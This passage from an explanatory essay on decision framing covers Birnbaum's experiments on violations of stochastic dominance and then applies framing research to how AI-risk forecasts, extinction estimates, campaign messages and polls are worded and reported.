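| Cumulative weights, either problem | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With separate weights, merging the red and green marbles in the better lottery cuts the weight of winning $45 from 0.200 to 0.156. Merging the blue and yellow marbles in the worse lottery cuts the weight of losing $15 from 0.102 to 0.081. These changes lower the value of the better lottery and raise that of the worse one enough to reverse their order. Cumulative weights give the same total however the outcomes are grouped. The estimates come from choices between other gambles and were made for the 1992 formula, so the first two rows show only how the older method can produce the reversal.

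Tversky and Kahneman admitted that the 1992 version of prospect theory could no longer explain violations of dominance in problems that aren't transparent. But it also no longer had to assume that people discard dominated options during editing, which some critics disliked. The trade was still odd, because in 1986 they had insisted that prospect theory made no normative claims, and in 1992 they gave up explaining one of their most striking observations partly because theorists wanted to keep a normative rule.

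The new formula can still accommodate Problem 2. It rules out a dominated choice within a single decision, but a person who applies it to two decisions separately can end up with a dominated pair. This explanation depends on how people frame the decisions, and the 1992 version has no formal theory of framing either.

### Colours or branches?

Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, points out that the 58% of 124 people who chose the worse option in Problem 8 are not reliably more than half. Perhaps the problem confused people and they guessed. The contrast with Problem 7 would still matter, because merging equal outcomes shouldn't turn a unanimous choice into an even split. But guesses would favor neither option, so they wouldn't support Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people's errors are systematic.

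Better evidence comes from a recipe that Birnbaum published in 1997. It starts with a gamble that has a 10% chance of paying $12 and a 90% chance of paying $96, and changes it in two ways:

- The better gamble divides the small prize, with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96.
- The worse gamble divides the large prize, with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

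Birnbaum predicted that most people would choose the worse gamble, and in a 1998 experiment about 70% of 100 students did. In Birnbaum's model, people see a gamble as a set of branches, one for each outcome listed, and two small branches get more weight than one large branch with the same total probability. Splitting the best outcome into two branches therefore makes a gamble look better, and splitting the worst makes it look worse. Under this model, the worse gamble has a value of 63.1 and the better one 45.8. Under cumulative prospect theory, the better one is slightly ahead, at 42.2 to 41.9.

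Tversky and Kahneman had partly blamed the colours in Problem 8, where a green marble pays more in the worse lottery. But Problems 7 and 8 differ in both their colours and their branches. Birnbaum varied the two separately with 157 students, using gambles built from the recipe. The shares who chose the worse gamble were:

| | Equal outcomes merged | Branches split to match |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours in both gambles | 74.6% | 14.6% |
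| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

The colours made almost no difference. This counts against one of Tversky and Kahneman's explanations but fits the other, that people give small chances more weight when they see them separately.

Birnbaum also tried pie charts, lists of tickets and other displays, and most people still chose the worse gamble when equal outcomes were merged. One display stated the chance of winning at least each amount, which is the information that defines stochastic dominance. With this display, 83% chose the worse gamble, compared with 62% in a control group, even though it should have made the better gamble obvious. The idea of transparency therefore has a weakness, because Tversky and Kahneman have no general test for it apart from whether people follow the dominance rule, and a display that seems clear to a theorist can lead more people to choose the worse gamble.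 Birnbaum's criterion, that each branch should have a partner of equal probability in the other gamble, is more definite and predicts the results much better.

### Can people learn to see dominance?

Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, tried to teach people to spot the better gamble. Some of them expected this to be easy. They used gambles built with Birnbaum's recipe. In their first experiment, which had a final sample of 1,072 people, 68% chose the worse gamble when equal outcomes were merged, compared with 18% when the branches of the two gambles matched.

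In the training, participants alternated between the merged and split displays at least six times and compared the prizes ticket by ticket. When they chose again from a merged display, the share who picked the worse gamble fell by only 11 percentage points. Of the 687 participants, 166 switched to the better gamble, but 92 switched to the worse one.

A second experiment with 1,998 people tested several explanations for this result. Violations stayed at about 66% in a group that waited instead of training, but fell from 70% to 59% in a comparable group that trained, so practice alone doesn't explain the small improvement. When participants could say they were indifferent, only 17 of 401 did so before training. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also repeated the choices to separate random errors from stable preferences. They estimated that 72% of the untrained group and 63% of the trained group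 truly preferred the worse gamble in the main problem, so guessing is a poor explanation.

The most informative question was which gamble was more likely to give a better outcome. Most people who chose the worse gamble said it was, so they weren't knowingly rejecting dominance. This supports the 1986 paper's claim that people accept the rule but fail to notice when it applies. The support is stronger here than in the disease problem, where many people still felt drawn to both answers after seeing that they conflicted. But the training results also show that people can see that the rule applies and miss it again moments later.

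Education helps somewhat. In Birnbaum's earlier internet studies, about 70% of high school graduates, 60% of people with bachelor's degrees and 50% of people with PhDs chose the worse gamble. Among those with PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making, 42% still did.

These rates come from gambles designed to produce the error, so they can't show how often people make it elsewhere. Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-outcome gambles. One gamble dominated the other in a third of the pairs, but the branch model predicted a violation in fewer than 2 cases per 10,000. Real offers are not random, though, and a seller who knows how these gambles are designed could use the same design to make an inferior offer look attractive.

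## How does framing affect what people are told and believe about AI risk?

Researchers use "framing" to mean two things. In equivalence framing, only the wording changes, as when one group reads that an AI system has a 10% chance of failing and another reads that it has a 90% chance of working. In emphasis framing, a writer stresses different facts or themes, such as job losses for one group and human extinction for another. A rough test is whether a reader could work out one version from the other. A reader can work out the 90% from the 10%, but can't work out how AI will affect employment from a warning about extinction.

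"Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions" can explain only equivalence framing, because invariance applies only to different descriptions of the same choice. People who worry more after reading about AI's effect on jobs than after reading about extinction have received different information, so their responses may be sensible. Emphasis can still mislead them, but it does so through what the writer leaves out. Researchers often change the wording and the content together, which makes it harder to tell which one affected people's responses.

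### Forecasts by AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks in two ways when machines will outperform people at everything. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups have to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

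| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap first appeared in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts has since run another with 1,580, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* headlines the results "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

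If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey, it was 69 years later. This looks like a failure of invariance, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Nobody knows how much of the gap each difference explains, though a survey that swapped the introductions would help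 to find out.

The other two wordings are much closer to equivalent. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were describing how the same probability rises over time. Yet respondents who gave years put a 50% chance on machines that outperform people at every task arriving within 17 years, while for those who gave probabilities the figure was 34 years.

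Respondents might take the numbers in a question as a hint, for example that 50 years is a sensible period to think about, which would make it more reasonable for the wording to affect their answers. But if such a weak hint can double the waiting time they estimate, they can't have held their estimates very firmly.

The trend is more reliable than the dates. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so researchers' expected dates had moved closer under either wording. AI Impacts gives the two wordings equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

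Wording had a smaller effect on estimates of extreme harm. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question was limited to the next 100 years, 41% did. The two questions aren't equivalent, and the lower figure makes sense because a time limit can only reduce the chance. A third group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. That chance should also be lower, since the question leaves out other causes, but 51% gave at least 10%. The median rose from 5% to 10%, but a small shift can produce that change when people answer in round numbers. Different people answered each version, so the 4-point difference between 47% and 51% could be due to chance.

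Reporting can also change what an estimate means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. The forum writer titotal criticised this step in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, someone who sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress might expect the whole panel to choose that scenario, and so answer 100%. The Institute corrected its wording.

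### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest effect of question format appeared in a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

The two formats are equivalent, but the questions also differed in content. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, people who answered in the "1 in X" form first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Someone could sensibly revise an estimate after reading these examples, because they give information about how small a probability can be. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. Prospect theory doesn't explain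 the result, because its decision weights describe how people use a probability they have been given, not how they come up with one.

AI Impacts doubts that people who say 5% really mean something tiny, at least among its own respondents. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it is hard to read 50% as meaning almost no chance. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought less. AI Impacts also points out that it knows of only one study with this effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better.

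These are good reasons not to divide the researchers' estimates by 750,000, but they do less to support the public's estimates. If the same population can give answers of both 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million, most people probably had no particular number in mind before someone asked. A headline that the public sees a 5% chance of extinction would then reflect the wording of the questionnaire as much as what the public believes.

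### Messages about AI risk

Tests of campaign messages almost always involve emphasis framing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which warnings would move Americans to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

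Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and that this could build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any message changes what they believe or do. In the focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, which is a difficulty for a campaign built on that theme. The scores also depend on the particular messages tested. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, the average rose to zero, which means people chose the theme's messages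 as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

This method also cannot show whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Respondents had to choose between messages, so one theme could score higher only if another scored lower. To test for distraction, researchers would need to show one group a warning about extinction and another group nothing, then ask both how much they worry about present harms.

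The FrameWorks Institute, a communications research organisation, used this type of comparison to study a different question. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults. Some people read a short message about AI and bias, while a control group went straight to the survey questions. The messages used definitions, metaphors and other ways of explaining the problem, including one that compared AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of biases in its data. This is emphasis framing too, because a metaphor suggests how a system works and what could go wrong. Comparing a message with the control group shows the effect of the whole message, including its facts. Isolating the metaphor's effect would require comparing two messages with the same facts. The experiments also ran from July 2022 to March 2023, when far fewer people had used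 a chatbot.

### What a change of wording does in a poll

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and found majorities for oversight of advanced AI in all eight of what it calls framings. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The results show that oversight is popular in many forms, at least as the group described them. The range doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because the policies and their alternatives also differed. But the wording probably did increase support, since the description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the description of no regulation placed all responsibility on users.

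In the same poll, support for banning a local data centre depended on the alternative. The ban was chosen by 57% of voters when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but by only 38% when it was one with mandatory safeguards. This looks even more like a framing effect, and the AI Policy Institute calls it "the same ban, two framings", but voters faced two different choices. A person who likes a data centre with safeguards best, a ban second and an unregulated data centre least would choose the ban in the first case and reject it in the second. Those preferences are consistent and violate neither invariance nor transitivity.

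In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a cleaner test of emphasis by showing half of their respondents four examples of AI safety research before asking how much society should prioritise it. The other half saw the same four examples and one about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference, and overall 70% wanted the research to have a higher priority. So extra emphasis doesn't always change opinions, at least among people who already know the subject.

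### A constructed example

Equivalence framing could affect a decision about AI. In a hypothetical case, a government expects an AI system for hospital supplies to bring $100 million in benefits. Its advisers estimate a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the whole benefit, which means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

Under the 1992 estimates for prospect theory, eliminating the 10% risk has a subjective value of 22.0 for ministers who regard the $100 million as already theirs and see a possible loss. The value is only 16.6 for those who start from zero and see a possible gain. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" therefore sounds more urgent than "a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe".

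Now suppose that a safeguard would eliminate the risk but cost $20 million. The ministers have to choose between a sure cost and a gamble:

| Reference point | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The full $100 million | Lose $20 million for sure: −31.4 | 10% chance of losing $100 million: −22.0 |
| Nothing | Gain $80 million for sure: 47.3 | 90% chance of gaining $100 million: 41.0 |

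In this example, ministers who think in gains would pay up to about $32 million for the safeguard, while those who think in losses would pay only up to about $13 million. At any price in between, the first group buys the safeguard and the second takes the gamble. Describing the risk in terms of losses is more alarming but leads to the less cautious choice, because the price of the safeguard then feels like a loss too.

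Either choice could be reasonable. The safeguard costs twice the average loss it prevents, but a cautious government might still want it. A choice that changes because an adviser counted from a different starting point is hard to defend. The figures don't apply to human extinction, because Tversky and Kahneman say the value curve's usual shape doesn't hold for ruinous losses.

A claim that a system is safe provided a safeguard holds can create pseudocertainty. Suppose a filter has an 80% chance of holding, and the system always causes harm if the filter fails. When the filter holds, the current system is safe 90% of the time and an upgraded version is always safe. A developer can truthfully say that the upgrade makes the system completely safe as long as the filter holds, but the upgrade raises the overall chance of safety from 72% to 80%.

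Someone who ignores the filter's chance of failing sees an improvement from 90% to certainty, which adds 0.288 to the decision weight under the 1992 formula for gains. The overall improvement, from 72% to 80%, adds only 0.060. The conditional claim makes the upgrade look almost five times as valuable and leaves out the remaining 20% chance of harm.

### How to present a risk

If people evaluate a problem in the form in which they receive it, whoever describes a risk has to state it in full for them. For the hospital system, a full statement might read: "We estimate a 10% chance of a failure over the next five years that destroys the $100 million benefit, and a 90% chance of no such failure. The safeguard would reduce the chance of failure to zero and leave a benefit of $80 million."

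This tells readers about both the deaths and the survivors. It also gives the baseline risk, which a claim such as "the safeguard halves the risk" leaves out. Halving a 20% risk prevents far more harm than halving a 0.2% risk. If the system depends on a filter, the statement should give the overall chance of harm, calculated by multiplying the probabilities at each stage.

The time span matters just as much, because a reader who sees only "a 10% chance of catastrophe" can't tell whether that means per year or over a century. A 10% chance per year, if it stays constant and each year is independent, becomes a 65% chance over a decade. A 10% chance over a century amounts to about 0.1% per year.

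The evidence that fuller descriptions help comes mainly from problems about disease and money. In the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared when the description of the certain programme included both how many people would be saved and how many would die. In the money problem, nearly everyone avoided the worse pair of choices once they saw the combined results. These findings support stating both the good and bad outcomes, along with the overall result, but they don't establish how well this works for AI risk, where the probabilities are disputed.

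More information doesn't always make a choice clearer, as Birnbaum's displays showed, and training people to convert descriptions themselves had little effect. It is therefore safer to write out the full statement each time and test it on readers before publishing it.

AI Impacts asks about the same forecast in several wordings and publishes the differences. This is more useful than a full statement when an estimate changes with the question, because a full statement can't correct the estimate. A policymaker who sees both 17 and 34 years learns how uncertain the forecast is, which an average of the two would hide.
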